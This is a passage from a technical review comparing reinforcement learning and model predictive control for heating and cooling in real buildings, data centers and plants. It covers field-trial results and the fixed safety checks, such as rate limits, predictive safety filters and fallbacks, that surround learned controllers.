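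In the field, the temperature rose about 0.5 K above the limit toward the end of the working day during a hot spell in August 2023. The valve was almost fully open, and the researchers attribute the violation to the weather and the ceiling's limited capacity. More cooling in the morning might have reduced it, if there was any capacity to spare. The reward also penalized small violations only lightly, because it squared them. Five minutes of cooling at the initial full power of 600 W incurred the same penalty as five minutes of a violation of about 0.3 K.

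This trial produced the 68% reduction in violations listed in the field-trial review. The baseline controller was an on/off rule that also pre-cooled the office. The agent that ran from July 1 to 19 had 69% fewer violations than the baseline and used 9% less cooling. The building then began to supply colder water, which raised the ceiling's capacity to about 750 W. A retrained agent ran from July 23 to August 21 and had 68% fewer violations than the baseline but used more cooling.

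The field comparison in this trial used a measured baseline, although Khabbazi and colleagues class it as simulated. The baseline rule ran for only six days in late June, before either agent, so the result depends heavily on the correction for weather. The trial's researchers multiplied each day's violations by the ratio of the average outdoor temperature to that day's, and by the same ratio for sunshine. If the average was 25 °C, a 20 °C day with half the usual sunshine would have its violations multiplied by 2.5. A room can absorb a good deal of heat before it reaches its limit, so violations don't rise in proportion to outdoor temperature in Celsius, and the 68% is therefore a rough figure.

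Silvestri and colleagues also excluded days on which the connection to the building failed for 2.5 hours or more, and a period when the ventilation was off. Connection failures became much more common in the last part of the trial. The default controller took over during these failures, so excluding those days made the comparison fairer to the agent, but it also left out some of what the occupants experienced.

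### A winter of imitation in the same office

Silvestri, Coraci and colleagues (2025) replaced simulator training with imitation in the same office (*Practical deployment of reinforcement learning for building controls*). An on/off rule controlled the room's heating for two weeks in November 2023, and a network learned to copy its valve commands. The network explained about 97% of the variation in the commands on held-out data. The agent then ran from February 23 to March 7, 2024, and kept learning with PPO.

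Around the sixth and seventh days, the agent left the heating off during working hours although the room was below its lower limit of 21 °C. The agent had copied the old controller and matched it well on average, but one of that controller's simplest rules was to always open the valve in this situation. The researchers believe the agent relied too heavily on its occupancy reading, as though body heat would soon warm the room. Imperfect copying or later learning could have caused this, but the trial doesn't show which.

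The reward may have contributed. The agent's discount factor was 0.95 per five-minute step, so comfort four hours ahead counted for only 9% as much as comfort now. The copied rule could start heating four hours before people arrived, and an agent with this discount factor had little reason to keep doing so. The SAC agent in the summer trial used 0.99, at which comfort four hours ahead still counts for 62%. (This is an inference from the settings, and the researchers don't offer it as an explanation.)

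The agent used 37.9 kWh of heat over the two weeks. The researchers compared it with other controllers run in a detailed simulation of the office with the same weather and occupancy. The agent used 41% less energy than the rule it had copied and had 43% fewer violations. A simple proportional-integral controller had 58% fewer violations than the agent but used about 45% more energy. The simulated temperature was typically off by about 0.5 °C, partly because the simulation did not include open doors and windows.

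Silvestri and colleagues credit the improvement largely to learning on site. That seems doubtful, because the agent updated its policy only once every 576 steps, or two days, which left time for about seven updates, all with a low learning rate. PPO also learns slowly here because it uses only data from its current policy. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues cite a comparison in a simulated data center in which SAC needed roughly a tenth as much data as methods of this type.

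Exploration led the agent to change the valve position at almost every step, which the researchers warn could shorten the valve's life. The ceiling smooths out these rapid changes, so they would barely show in a temperature log.

### A month each in an Indiana house

Mulayim and colleagues provide the best comparison of RL and MPC in a home, because both ran in the same occupied house. The house is a detached, all-electric building of 208 m² in West Lafayette, Indiana, built in the 1920s. It is heated by an air-to-air heat pump, with electric resistance elements as backup. The backup is much less efficient, so abruptly raising the setpoint on a cold morning can be expensive if it turns the backup on.

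The occupants wanted 18 °C from midnight to 6 am and 20 °C at other times, with no comfort band. Both controllers weighed energy and peak power against a penalty for each degree-hour away from these targets. Comfort was therefore a soft constraint, except that neither controller could send a setpoint below 17 °C.

The baseline, the heat pump's usual operation without a supervisory controller, alternated with MPC during the winter of 2022–23. RL ran two years later, from January 23 to February 23, 2025, so any change in the house or its occupants in the meantime would affect the RL result more than the MPC result. After the researchers removed days with missing data or less than 20 hours of operation by one controller, each of the two monthly trials had 23 usable days.

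| | Baseline | MPC | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable days | 65 | 23 | 23 |
| Average indoor temperature | 19.9 °C | 19.1 °C | 18.3 °C |
| Energy saving, adjusted for weather | – | 18.1% | 20.9% |
| 95% confidence interval | – | 4.4 to 30.9% | 2.6 to 38.4% |
| Energy saving, also adjusted for indoor temperature | – | 11.3% | 8.0% |
| 95% confidence interval | – | 7.3 to 15.2% | 4.1 to 11.9% |
| Predicted percentage dissatisfied, average | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |
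| Predicted percentage dissatisfied, highest | 21.8% | 24.7% | 29.2% |

(An earlier preprint gave savings of 20% for MPC and 22% for RL.)

The first pair of savings comes from relating each day's energy use to the outdoor temperature, so it includes energy saved by letting the house get colder. The second pair relates energy use to the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature, so it measures only how efficiently the equipment maintained that difference. RL saved more by the first method and MPC by the second, but their savings did not differ by a statistically significant amount in either case.

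The published fits imply that on a day averaging 0 °C outdoors, with the house at each controller's average indoor temperature, the baseline would use about 52 kWh, MPC 42 kWh and RL 40 kWh. Lower indoor temperatures alone would account for about 4 of the 9 kWh that MPC saved and most of RL's saving, about 8 of 12 kWh. The rest probably came largely from using less backup heat. On one cold day the backup came on three times under the baseline and once under each of the new controllers.

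The house was colder partly because the occupants' targets averaged 19.5 °C over the day, while the baseline averaged 19.9 °C. A programmable thermostat following the same schedule would have achieved some of the saving, but the trial didn't include one. RL let the house get much colder than the schedule called for, to 1.2 K below the average target, compared with 0.4 K for MPC.

### Complaints without violations

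The predicted percentage dissatisfied estimates what percentage of people would find given conditions uncomfortable. Practitioners usually accept up to 10%, so MPC was just within the limit and RL exceeded it. Because the researchers assumed constant clothing and activity, this measure is just another way of expressing indoor temperature. They do not report Kelvin-hours.

Occupants could also fill in a survey whenever they felt uncomfortable, and they did so three times during the RL trial. The first report came on the second day, after the house had become quite cold. The other two came on February 13 and 15, when it was −11 °C and 0 °C outdoors. Both times, the setpoint and the indoor temperature were 18 °C, the temperature the occupants had said they wanted at that time.

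A violation log based on the schedule would have missed both of these later complaints. Perhaps the walls were colder than usual, or someone was awake when the schedule assumed everyone was in bed, but three reports from one household are too few to determine the cause. The paper mentions no discomfort reports under MPC and describes comfort as acceptable.

Part of the difference in comfort came from how each controller set its penalty for discomfort. Every 12 hours, the MPC software searched a range of penalties for the lowest one that kept the predicted percentage dissatisfied below 10%. It then raised this penalty by a tenth for the day and cut it to a fifth for the night. The resulting average was 9.9%, just below the 10% target. The RL agent had a fixed penalty of $3 per kelvin-hour in its reward, which affected its decisions only through gradual changes to its internal weights. An RL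 agent that adjusted its discomfort penalty better might have kept the house warmer and saved less.

### Why the first day was cold

Mulayim and colleagues originally planned to use Gnu-RL, a 2019 design by Chen, Cai and Bergés. Gnu-RL pretrains an agent on records from the existing HVAC system and then improves it during operation, according to a TU Delft summary. Its policy is a small MPC problem. The software calculates how a slight change in a parameter of the model or the objective would change the best action, and uses this to adjust the parameters.

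The original design, Gnu-RL, proved unworkable in the house because of what the researchers call practical limitations. They don't describe each one, but two can be inferred from what they changed. Gnu-RL fitted a general linear model whose coefficients had no physical meaning, so an engineer could not easily tell whether they were plausible, and someone had to set the weights on comfort and energy by hand. Its replacement, Ibex-RL, has a model with six physical quantities, such as the house's heat capacity and resistance to heat loss, and learns three cost weights from past operation. The redesign took a doctoral student about 45 days of work.

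Copying the old controller and learning how the house behaves require different data. Like BCOOLER's networks, a thermal model learns little from records in which nothing varies. The MPC training data varied somewhat because the occupants had lowered the thermostat at night. The RL training data came from a different November and contained mostly constant setpoints. Deliberately varying the temperature would have helped the model, but the agent would then have copied the variations.

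Some of the fitted RL models predicted temperature quite well but greatly underestimated the heating's effect. The researchers found this by simulating an hour at full power, a check similar to the one that revealed faults in the networks in BCOOLER. They chose the model that best reproduced the old controller's power use, even though its temperature error on validation data was 0.64 °C, compared with 0.41 °C for a typical MPC prediction.

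The copied policy began with a weight on temperature of almost zero. One likely reason is that when the temperature hardly ever leaves its target, the records contain little information about how strongly to correct a deviation. The house got uncomfortably cold on the first day, although imitation was meant to provide a safe starting point and may well have prevented more erratic behavior. The agent updated itself every two hours, and the weight rose to about one within that day and more slowly afterwards.

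To avoid this, Mulayim and colleagues suggest choosing the initial cost weights offline, using historical weather and temperatures to score plans against the real objective. But the agent might then miss useful habits in the records, such as avoiding backup heat, which Ibex-RL learned from them without being programmed to.

### Planned kilowatts and actual heat

One source of error in the Indiana house was rounding to the thermostat's half-degree steps. Another was that both controllers measured temperature in the return-air duct, while the thermostat used its own sensor elsewhere. For example, the agent might plan to heat the return air from 19.0 °C to 19.7 °C in an hour and send the thermostat a rounded setpoint of 19.5 °C. If the thermostat's sensor already reads 19.5 °C, the heat pump stays off, and the return air might fall to 18.8 °C, 0.9 K colder than planned. The agent's prediction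 might have been correct if the heat pump had run.

The thermostat often stopped the heating early in this way, and energy use fell below what the agent had planned. MPC had the same problem, but its model was fixed, so each error affected only the hours that followed. The RL agent updated its model every night to reduce the difference between planned and measured temperatures. When planned heat never arrived, the update could therefore make the house appear to lose heat faster than it did.

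The learned parameters moved in roughly that direction. The estimated resistance to heat loss fell from 1.07 to about 0.9 °C per kilowatt during the month. The estimated area through which sunshine warms the house became negative, which would mean that sunshine cooled it. The researchers suggest the gap between planned and actual power and the lack of informative variation in the data as possible causes. Most parameters were still changing when the trial ended.

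An error in the solar estimate could lead to a violation. If the model predicts that sunshine will cool the house, the agent will heat more before a sunny afternoon, when it should heat less. There is no evidence that this happened in the trial, and the researchers argue that the model's physical structure kept its behavior reasonable. One month of data is too little to determine whether the parameters would eventually have settled or drifted further.

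Lost messages can also corrupt an RL agent's training data. If an internet fault prevents a setpoint from reaching the thermostat, a fixed MPC controller loses one command, but an RL agent that records the command as executed also learns from a result that the command did not produce. Mulayim and colleagues recommend reading the setpoint back from the thermostat and excluding the hour from training if it doesn't match the command. Problems with outside software or the measuring system interrupted their RL trial five times, for about seven days in total. Each interruption took half a day to two days of work to resolve.

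### Comparing methods in real buildings

Such practical problems are easy to overlook when comparing algorithms in simulation. *Lessons Learned from Data-Driven Building Control Experiments* (Di Natale, Lian et al., 2022) compares three methods from the perspective of people who had run them in buildings: MPC with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates its own uncertainty; predictive control that works directly from recorded inputs and outputs, the family that includes the EPFL controllers with comfort budgets; and deep RL. The paper judges them by data requirements, ease of use, computation and robustness.

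The house and office trials all needed modest amounts of data, from two weeks of records for the office agents to about a month for each controller in Indiana. The simulator-trained agent needed the equivalent of more than seven years of practice, almost all of it simulated. For a new house that already has sensor records, Mulayim and colleagues estimate nine engineer-days for their MPC controller and six for RL. They call the estimate speculative, and at US labor rates even one day could cost as much as a typical home saves on energy in several years.

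Computation and robustness matter more in the longest of these comparisons, *Long-term experimental evaluation and comparison of advanced controls for HVAC systems* (Wang and Dong, 2024), which tested three controllers in a commercial building testbed for more than five months. The first was an SAC agent. The second, hierarchical data-driven predictive control, divides decisions between individual rooms and the central system. The third, differentiable predictive control, trains a control policy by working backward through a model of the building.

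The hierarchical controller used over 50% less energy than the baseline, RL used 48% less, and differentiable predictive control used 30.6% less. According to the abstract, all three maintained indoor environmental quality, but it gives no violation figures. The savings are far above the 15% average for commercial trials that passed the review's filters, so they may reflect the testbed and its baseline more than what a typical office could expect.

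The hierarchical controller took minutes to make each decision, while the two learned policies took milliseconds once trained. It also performed worse when the room and system levels lacked information from each other, a problem that did not affect the learned policies. But most control failures came from communication errors in the software interface between the controllers and the building, which a better algorithm would not have prevented. The effect of these failures on comfort would have depended on the weather and on which setpoints the equipment followed during them.

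## Safeguards outside the learned policy

Software outside the controller determines what a building's equipment does when the connection to the controller fails, and it also matters when the controller sends a bad command. Designers therefore often surround a learned policy with a safety envelope, a set of fixed checks that alter or block its commands. Because the checks are not learned, training can't weaken them.

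Suppose an agent asks to open a chilled-water valve. Its request might pass through five checks:

| Check | What it guarantees | What it needs from sensors and models | What must be safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command bounds | The command is within a fixed range | Nothing, once someone has chosen the range | Every command in the range |
| Rate limit | The command changes by at most a set amount per step | The valve's last position | Moving slowly |
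| Minimum run time | Equipment doesn't start or stop too often | A timer and the equipment's on/off status | Staying in the present state until the time is up |
| Predictive safety filter | Predicted readings stay within their limits | The building's present state, a model and forecasts | A backup plan that ends somewhere the building can stay |
| Fallback | The baseline controller takes over | A trigger that works | The baseline, starting from wherever the agent left the building |

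### Limits on the command

If the valve is at 40% and the agent requests 90%, bounds of 0 to 100% allow the request, but a rate limit of 10 percentage points per five minutes cuts it to 50%. If the agent malfunctioned and requested 0% instead, the valve would move only to 30% in the first five minutes, which leaves some time to notice the error.

But suppose the room is already at its limit of 24 °C and warming by 3 K an hour, and each further 10 percentage points of valve opening slows the warming by 0.75 K an hour (these numbers are invented). With the valve at 90%, the room would start to cool immediately. Under the rate limit, it keeps warming for 15 minutes and reaches 24.4 °C. Even if the agent now requests full opening at every step, the valve takes 25 minutes to open fully, and the room spends almost 40 minutes above its limit. The rate limit therefore does not by itself keep the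 room temperature within its limit, even when every command obeys it.

The same is true of simple bounds, such as the minimum setpoint of 17 °C in the Indiana house. This rule only ensured that the thermostat would call for heat below about 17 °C. An earlier account of the trial, *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, credits it with ensuring that the house never fell to unsafe temperatures, whatever the policy did. But if the heat pump had broken down in January, the house would have kept getting colder even though the setpoint met the minimum.

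Minimum run times keep equipment in its current state, so they are safe only if that state is safe. In *Experimental analysis of data-driven control for a building heating system*, Costanzo, Iacovella and colleagues (2015) combined such a rule with temperature limits. Their RL agent ran two air conditioners as heaters in a living laboratory. A backup controller turned the heating on at the lower temperature limit and off above the upper one. Once the heating was on, it stayed on until the room reached the upper limit, which prevented frequent switching. The agent therefore decided only when to start heating, and if it started just before the electricity price rose, it could not turn the heating off early.

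The laboratory results are qualitative and include no violation figures. The backup rule reacts only once the room has reached a limit, so a violation could still occur if the heater is weak or the room responds slowly. *PhysQ* (2022), a simulation study, uses a similar backup that checks the temperature every minute. When the backup overrides the agent, it keeps its own command until the end of the time slot, again to limit switching.

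A penalty in the reward can also discourage short runs. *Learning to Modulate, Not to Cycle* (2026) includes the cost of compressor wear in a heat pump's reward, which gives the agent a reason to run the compressor steadily. This does not guarantee a minimum run time, because the agent can still choose a short run when other terms in the reward outweigh the penalty.

Overriding a learning agent can also corrupt its training data, as lost messages could in the Indiana house. In *Reinforcement Learning Applied to an Electric Water Heater* (2015), the agent avoids this by measuring the command that the backup actually carried out.

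### Checking where a command leads

A room can be within its limits now and already be certain to leave them. Command limits can't detect this, but a predictive safety filter can. It looks for the smallest change to the agent's command that still leaves the building a way to stay within its limits:

minimize (u − u_agent)², subject to: some plan that starts with u keeps every predicted reading within its limits and ends in a safe set

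Here u_agent is the agent's command and u is the command the filter sends. The safe set is a set of states from which a simple controller can keep the building within its limits indefinitely. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues explain in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) that this set can be small because the plan only has to reach it. If such a plan already exists for the agent's command, the filter sends that command unchanged.

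The house in the earlier cooling example has a 7 kW air conditioner and an upper limit of 21 °C. At 4 pm it is at 20.5 °C, with 32 °C outdoors and a forecast of 35 °C between 5 and 6 pm. The agent selects 4.5 kW of cooling, which would bring the house to just under 21 °C by 5 pm and so pass a one-hour-ahead check. But in the next hour the house would reach 21.2 °C even with the air conditioner at full power. The filter therefore raises the first hour's cooling to 5.4 kW, which leaves the house at 20.8 °C at 5 pm and 21.0 °C at 6 pm. From then on, the air conditioner can hold 21 °C as long as the outdoor temperature is no higher than 33 °C. This assumption about the evening's weather defines the safe set.

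MPC with hard constraints makes a similar calculation, but uses it to choose the plan that best meets its objective. The filter only checks that a safe plan exists and leaves the choice to the agent.

The guarantee holds if the model and forecasts are exact. If the temperature between 5 and 6 pm turned out to be 37 °C, the house would reach 21.2 °C despite the filter. Robust versions therefore keep a margin inside the limits that covers the largest expected error. A small margin would sometimes allow violations, but one large enough for every open window and unexpected party would leave the agent little freedom.

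The filter also needs a fallback for when it finds no plan. The filter in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) follows the last plan it found, which still leads to the safe set if the errors have stayed within the margin. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn in *Predictive control barrier functions* that even minor deviations from the model's assumptions can make a filter fail. They add a second optimization problem with soft constraints. It always has a solution, which steers the system back toward states where the original filter works. BCOOLER's filter in the chiller plants had no such backup plan and returned control to the baseline when no candidate passed.

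Another method that Schoellig and colleagues describe, model predictive shielding, might suit buildings better. It simulates a fixed backup policy from the state that the agent's command would lead to, and it blocks the command if the backup could not keep the system within its limits. A building already has a candidate for the backup in its baseline controller. The check would need a model of the building and the baseline together, but engineers would not have to trust a new emergency plan. (This application to the baseline is an inference.)

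### Filters in simulated buildings

There appears to be no published field test of a predictive safety filter in a building. Jüni, Montazeri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility*, mention two earlier MPC-based filters for building control. They object that these filters are hard to use widely because each building needs its own approximate model.

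One filter needs no building model because it enforces a limit on energy use. A grid operator asks the building to use no more than a certain amount of energy over a few hours. At each step, the filter divides the remaining energy by the remaining time and uses the result to adjust the agent's heating command. For example, if 6 kWh remains for three hours, the average is 2 kW. In a simulation based on an apartment in Dübendorf, the building complied with every request and saved up to 50% compared with a rule-based controller. Comfort violations were slightly higher than with the same kind of agent without the filter.

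That increase makes sense because the room gets colder when the energy allowance runs low. The filter can keep energy use within the allowance without predicting anything, since energy use follows directly from the command, but room temperature does not.

Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, instead check the policy once, after training. They calculate a limit on how much the neural network's command can change when its inputs change, and use it to show that temperatures starting in a safe range stay there. Their PPO policy passed with a margin of 2.003 °C. The margin is calculated to three decimal places, but this precision doesn't measure how closely the simulated home resembles a real one.

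Safety filters have worked on real machines in fields other than building control. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) reports that, in experiments with a small quadrotor, constraints were violated 3% of the time with the training method that made the most use of the filter's corrections, compared with 48% for standard training. This result may not carry over to buildings, because a quadrotor follows well-known equations and responds within a fraction of a second, while a building responds over hours and is affected by what its occupants do, such as opening windows.

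### Keeping a house below 100 amperes

Simpler safeguards have run in occupied homes, and the best documented one protected an electrical limit. Many older American houses have electrical panels rated at 100 A. Replacing gas appliances with electric ones can push a house's current above that, and a new panel and service connection can cost $2,000 to $10,000. *Protecting residential electrical panels and service through model predictive control* (Pergantis, Reyes Premer and colleagues, 2024) tested whether software could keep the current low enough to avoid that upgrade. The test ran for 31 days from December 25, 2023, with temperatures down to −20 °C, in the Indiana house where Mulayim and colleagues later tested RL.

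The danger was that appliances running at the same time could together draw more than 100 A. When the heat pump defrosted its outdoor unit, it used backup heating elements that drew 40, 60 or 80 A. With the backup heat drawing 60 A, the compressor 7 A and the water heater 19 A, only 14 A remained for the rest of the house.

The controller had two layers. Every five minutes, MPC planned the heat pump's and water heater's setpoints over the next 12 hours, using eight scenarios for hot-water use and cautious assumptions about the other appliances. The researchers first wrote the 100 A limit as a hard constraint, but the optimization problem often had no solution, so they made the constraint soft, with a penalty of $1 million per ampere above the limit.

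Below this, a set of fixed rules checked the house every 30 seconds. If the current got too high, the rules turned off the water heater and lowered the heat pump's setpoint. They also predicted defrosting from a falling supply-air temperature and turned off the water heater in advance. The final rules predicted every defrost, with a few false alarms.

The current stayed below 100 A except in one five-minute step, when a Wi-Fi delay left the water heater on during a defrost and the current reached 104 A. A typical 100 A breaker can carry up to 115 A for five minutes without tripping, so this would have been harmless even in a house with a 100 A panel. The test house had two 200 A panels, and the 100 A limit existed only in the experiment.

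During a baseline period the previous winter, the current had exceeded 100 A for a total of 70 minutes, and three of the peaks would probably have tripped even a new breaker. The trial was colder and the house had more occupants, which makes the improvement more impressive. However, the water heater had run in a more efficient mode during the baseline winter, so the researchers used a model to estimate what it would otherwise have drawn. They also changed the heat pump's own settings so that it used less backup heat for defrosting in milder weather, and some of the improvement came from that change.

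Protecting the current limit caused violations of the water temperature limit. The water fell below 36.6 °C four times while someone was using it, for a total of four minutes, because the rules had turned off the water heater before back-to-back showers. The researchers began preheating the water twice a day, which helped but did not eliminate the problem. The occupants reported no discomfort in periodic surveys.

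This limit is well suited to an outside safeguard. A meter measures the current directly, switching off an appliance lowers it at once, and occupants can do without their water heater for a while. The safeguard needs no model of the building to ensure that its backup action will work. Its weak point was communication, and Pergantis and colleagues suggest using a channel other than Wi-Fi and giving the devices simple rules to follow when messages fail. In a house with a real 100 A panel, the breaker would be a last check that doesn't depend on messages, but it would cut off the power.

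### Two hotels and 104 units in shadow mode

The safety envelope that Ali and colleagues describe (November 2026) is much more elaborate, but it has not yet been used in live control. Their system covers two hotels. A small computer in each runs a forecaster that predicts temperatures, an RL agent that chooses chilled-water valve positions, and a statistical baseline for estimating savings. Since September 19, 2026, the agent has run on 104 units in one hotel in shadow mode, which means the system logs its commands but does not execute them. The team tested the energy baseline in the other hotel, which has 545 rooms.

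The forecaster updates itself every five minutes, so a faulty reading could corrupt it. Five input checks reduce this risk by filling in missing readings, clipping implausible temperatures, replacing values that are not numbers, capping how much one update can change the network, and stopping the program from loading a mismatched model. In a replay of hotel records, the forecaster recovered from three sudden spikes of 3 to 5 °C within 45 minutes.

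These checks have two gaps. A sensor that always reads 2 °C too low would pass because its values are plausible. The paper describes the checks for the forecaster, whose predictions the agent does not yet use, so the checks don't protect the valve commands.

The system applies two fixed limits to each command. It must be between 0 and 100%, and it can differ by at most 10 points from the last executed command, regardless of its source. The second limit prevents a jump when control passes from the existing controller to the agent. The system also holds each command for three five-minute cycles and ignores changes of less than 2 points.

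Together, these limits could slow the response considerably. If the hold applies after every change, the valve in the earlier example would take 75 minutes to open fully instead of 25, and the room would reach 25.1 °C instead of 24.4 °C. Each rule is reasonable on its own, and the combination triples the excursion. (This is a calculation from the published settings, and no such event has occurred.)

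Software can promote a unit from shadow to active mode after at least five hours if its predicted violation rate is below 40%. An operator can also promote it. If an active unit's measured violation rate reaches 60%, the software demotes it. A separate register must also list a unit as live before any command reaches its valve. This extra check is sensible because, in tests of the software, 78 of the 104 units reported that they were active when they should have had no control, although the system was still withholding their commands.

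The thresholds look lenient, since a unit could be outside its comfort limits more than half the time and remain active. Five hours is also very short, because a unit could pass overnight without running through a hot afternoon. The team's simulation of one unit gave violation rates of 57% under the existing controller and 42% under the agent. If the thresholds use the same definition of a violation, the existing controller was just below the level for demotion and the agent would not have qualified for promotion.

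The decision to promote the agent has to use a predicted rate because the existing controller still determines the temperatures in shadow mode. If the agent advises 50% and the existing controller sends 40%, the next reading reflects the 40% command. The rate limit is then applied from 40%, so the trial never tests the effect of several consecutive commands from the agent.

Shadow mode is still useful for finding other problems. The agent's advice generally moved in the right direction as rooms got warmer, with a correlation of 0.55, but it jumped between extremes on the fan-coil units, a type the agent had not been trained for. These units' fans were off in 23% of cycles, although the historical data had shown them as always on. The hotel's energy meter was awaiting repair, so the team could not estimate energy use.

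Ali and colleagues acknowledge that no comfort or energy outcome under the agent's control has been established, and they label which results come from real data and which from simulation.

### Failures that command limits would not stop

Two failures during the agent's development show how much the command limits do not prevent. In the first, a reward for using less energy than a target encouraged the agent to close the valve. The discomfort penalty had a weight of 0.4 and stopped growing once the room was 2 °C from its target temperature, so it could never subtract more than 0.4 points per step. An energy bonus of 0.5 for closing the valve would outweigh that penalty however hot the room became.

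The team removed the bonus for using less than the target, but the agent still loses points for using more, and the discomfort penalty is still capped. In one simulated training run, the room was more than 2 °C from its target temperature for 11 to 51% of steps, and during those steps the discomfort penalty gave the agent no information about which way to change the temperature.

The second failure was in the simulator built from the hotel's logs, described earlier. The existing controller opens valves when rooms are hot, so for some units the simulator learned that open valves go with hot rooms, but not that opening a valve cools the room. An agent trained in this simulator could learn to close the valve to cool a room.

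On most units, the simulated temperature hardly responded to the valve. One agent trained for 600,000 steps without improving, because its actions made no difference. A newer version of the agent needs no simulator and learns each night from recorded operating data.

In both failures, the agent would close a valve when the room needed cooling. The fixed limits would allow this, because 0% is within the bounds and a valve at 40% can close completely in four permitted steps. Of the safeguards on the agent's commands, only automatic demotion responds to the room's temperature, and it triggers only when the violation rate reaches 60%. A tighter rule, such as returning control to the existing controller whenever a room is 1 °C too warm and its valve is closing, would catch both failures much sooner. It would need a working temperature sensor but no model.

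Before a new version of the nightly learner replaces the old one, the software scores it using data from Sundays held out from training. The scores measure how closely the new version follows recorded behavior and whether its larger departures go in a physically sensible direction, but they can't measure how comfortable a room would have been. In a replay of 60 days, an early version drifted 49 to 90 points from the existing valve commands, so the team added a penalty for departing from the current policy. The penalty makes sudden changes less likely, but it also preserves any mistakes in that policy.

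The next step is an active pilot, in which the agent and the existing controller would alternate days. The team estimates that measuring a 10% energy saving to within half its size, at 68% confidence, would take about four weeks, and that a 5% saving would take about four months.

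## Data centers and industrial plants

When an agent wrongly closes a valve in a hotel, a room gets warm and the guest complains. In a data center, the same mistake could overheat servers and shut them down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Tropical Air Free-Cooled Data Center Control* (2020) gives this risk as a reason not to let an agent learn there by trial and error. In a chemical plant, the mistake could spoil the product or stop production.

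Problems also develop faster than in a house. In a server room with 610 kW of computers and 2,000 m³ of air, the air would warm by 1 K about every four seconds if all cooling stopped and only the air absorbed the heat. Racks, walls and floors slow this down considerably, but the staff would probably have only minutes to react. Data centers and many plants also run day and night, so operators cannot test a controller while the building is empty.

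The limits are more varied too. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) lists temperature limits for safety, concentration limits for product quality, caps on emissions, and physical limits such as tank capacity. According to the survey, process plants typically need to satisfy such limits at every step, during and after training. Most constrained RL methods aim to satisfy them only on average and only after training.

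Industrial plants rely on interlocks, fixed rules that block an action or stop equipment under certain conditions, whatever the controller requests. In a hypothetical example, a distillation column should be half full of liquid, with an alarm at 70% and an interlock that shuts off the feed at 85%. If an agent lets the level climb, the interlock stops the feed before the column overflows. A log that counts only levels above 90% would show no violations, even though the agent's actions had stopped production, so a plant's violation report needs to include interlock trips.

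### Three hours of exploration on a server floor

*Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu et al., 2018) describes an MPC controller that Google researchers ran in a large data center. The servers stand in rows between cold aisles, which supply cooling air, and hot aisles, which collect exhaust. Dozens of air handlers cool the exhaust with chilled water and blow it back into the cold aisles. Previously, each air handler had its own PID controller, and some worked at full capacity while others did little. The MPC controller replaced the PID controllers and set every fan speed and water valve directly every 30 seconds.

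The researchers wanted to run close to the upper limits on cold-aisle temperature and air pressure without exceeding them. But the optimization problem contains no such upper limits. It has a target for each reading x and a charge for using each control u:

minimize the sum of q·(x − x_target)² + r·(u − u_min)²

The weights q and r set the importance of each term. Only the commands have hard limits. Each fan speed and valve position must stay within a range and can change by only a set amount per step. The software calculates the commands so that they cannot break either limit.

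This determines what happens when the controller can't meet every limit. The command limits always hold, and the weights divide the remaining error between temperature and pressure. Suppose the valves are fully open, the aisle is still 2 units too warm, and each unit of temperature error removed by running the fans faster adds one unit of pressure error. With equal weights, and ignoring the cost of running the fans, the controller would settle at an error of 1 unit in each. If temperature had four times the weight, the errors would be 0.4 and 1.6 units. A strict priority list with temperature first would eliminate the temperature error and leave 2 units of pressure error. That seems better if heat damages servers and pressure only affects efficiency. The squared penalty is also the same for an aisle that is half a degree too cold as for one that is half a degree too warm.

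The model is linear and predicts each reading from the previous two and a half minutes of data at nearby sensors and air handlers. To fit it, the researchers varied every fan speed and valve position at random for three hours, within a range that past operation had shown to be safe. They also fitted a model to a week of ordinary records, which contained 56 times as much data, but the controller using that model had 7% higher operating costs and strayed from its targets more often. As in the chiller plants described earlier, the existing controllers had varied the fan speeds and valve positions too little for a model to learn their effects.

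Each version of the controller ran for about a day. With the best model, temperature was within 0.25 °C of its target and pressure within a similarly narrow band in 86% of the data. The researchers left out the other 14% when comparing costs. Some of those readings were probably too cold, which would not be a violation, but the paper doesn't give the upper limits or count the readings above them. The controller also used the median of each local group of sensors, which protects it from a faulty sensor but could mask a single overheating rack.

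Compared with a week of PID control, MPC cut the cost of cooling the server floor by 6% when it used the same kind of temperature target, and by about 9% when it controlled the cold-aisle temperature directly. Lazic and colleagues attribute the potential saving partly to joint control of all the air handlers and partly to running at slightly higher temperatures and pressures, so some of it came from reducing the margin to the operating limits. The PID controllers held their temperature target more closely than MPC did, and they were cheaper to run when server load was low and the chilled water was cool.

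### From recommendations to direct control

Google first used machine learning to advise on cooling. In 2016 it reported that this had cut cooling energy by up to 40%, a figure the industry still cites, according to Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026). The institute warns that such figures are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what other data centers can save.

Operators of the 2016 system found that reviewing its recommendations and carrying them out by hand took too much effort. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes its successor, which controls the cooling directly in several data centers. Every five minutes, neural networks in the cloud use thousands of sensor readings to predict the results of possible actions. The system discards actions whose predicted results are too uncertain and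 chooses the remaining action that uses the least energy while satisfying the operators' safety limits. The data center's own control system then checks the command against separate limits before carrying it out.

If the system violates a safety limit, it automatically switches to a neutral state, gradually so as to avoid sudden changes. Operators can also switch to conventional rules at any time. Google restricted the system to a narrower operating range than it might have used, which reduced the savings.

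*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count Google's data centers as confirmed RL without a public primary source showing that the controller used RL rather than predictive control. The published description fits either method. The later chiller trials used a similar sequence of prediction, filtering and fallback, which matters more for safety than how the controller is classified.

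Gamble and Gao report that the improvement in cooling efficiency over the historical baseline grew from 12% at launch to about 30% after nine months. The plotted line is a trailing twelve-month figure, so it may include results from the recommendation system. Weather, servers and equipment may also have been different during the baseline period. One operator noted that the system had learned to make colder water than usual in winter, which reduced energy use. At least some of the saving therefore didn't require running closer to an upper temperature limit.

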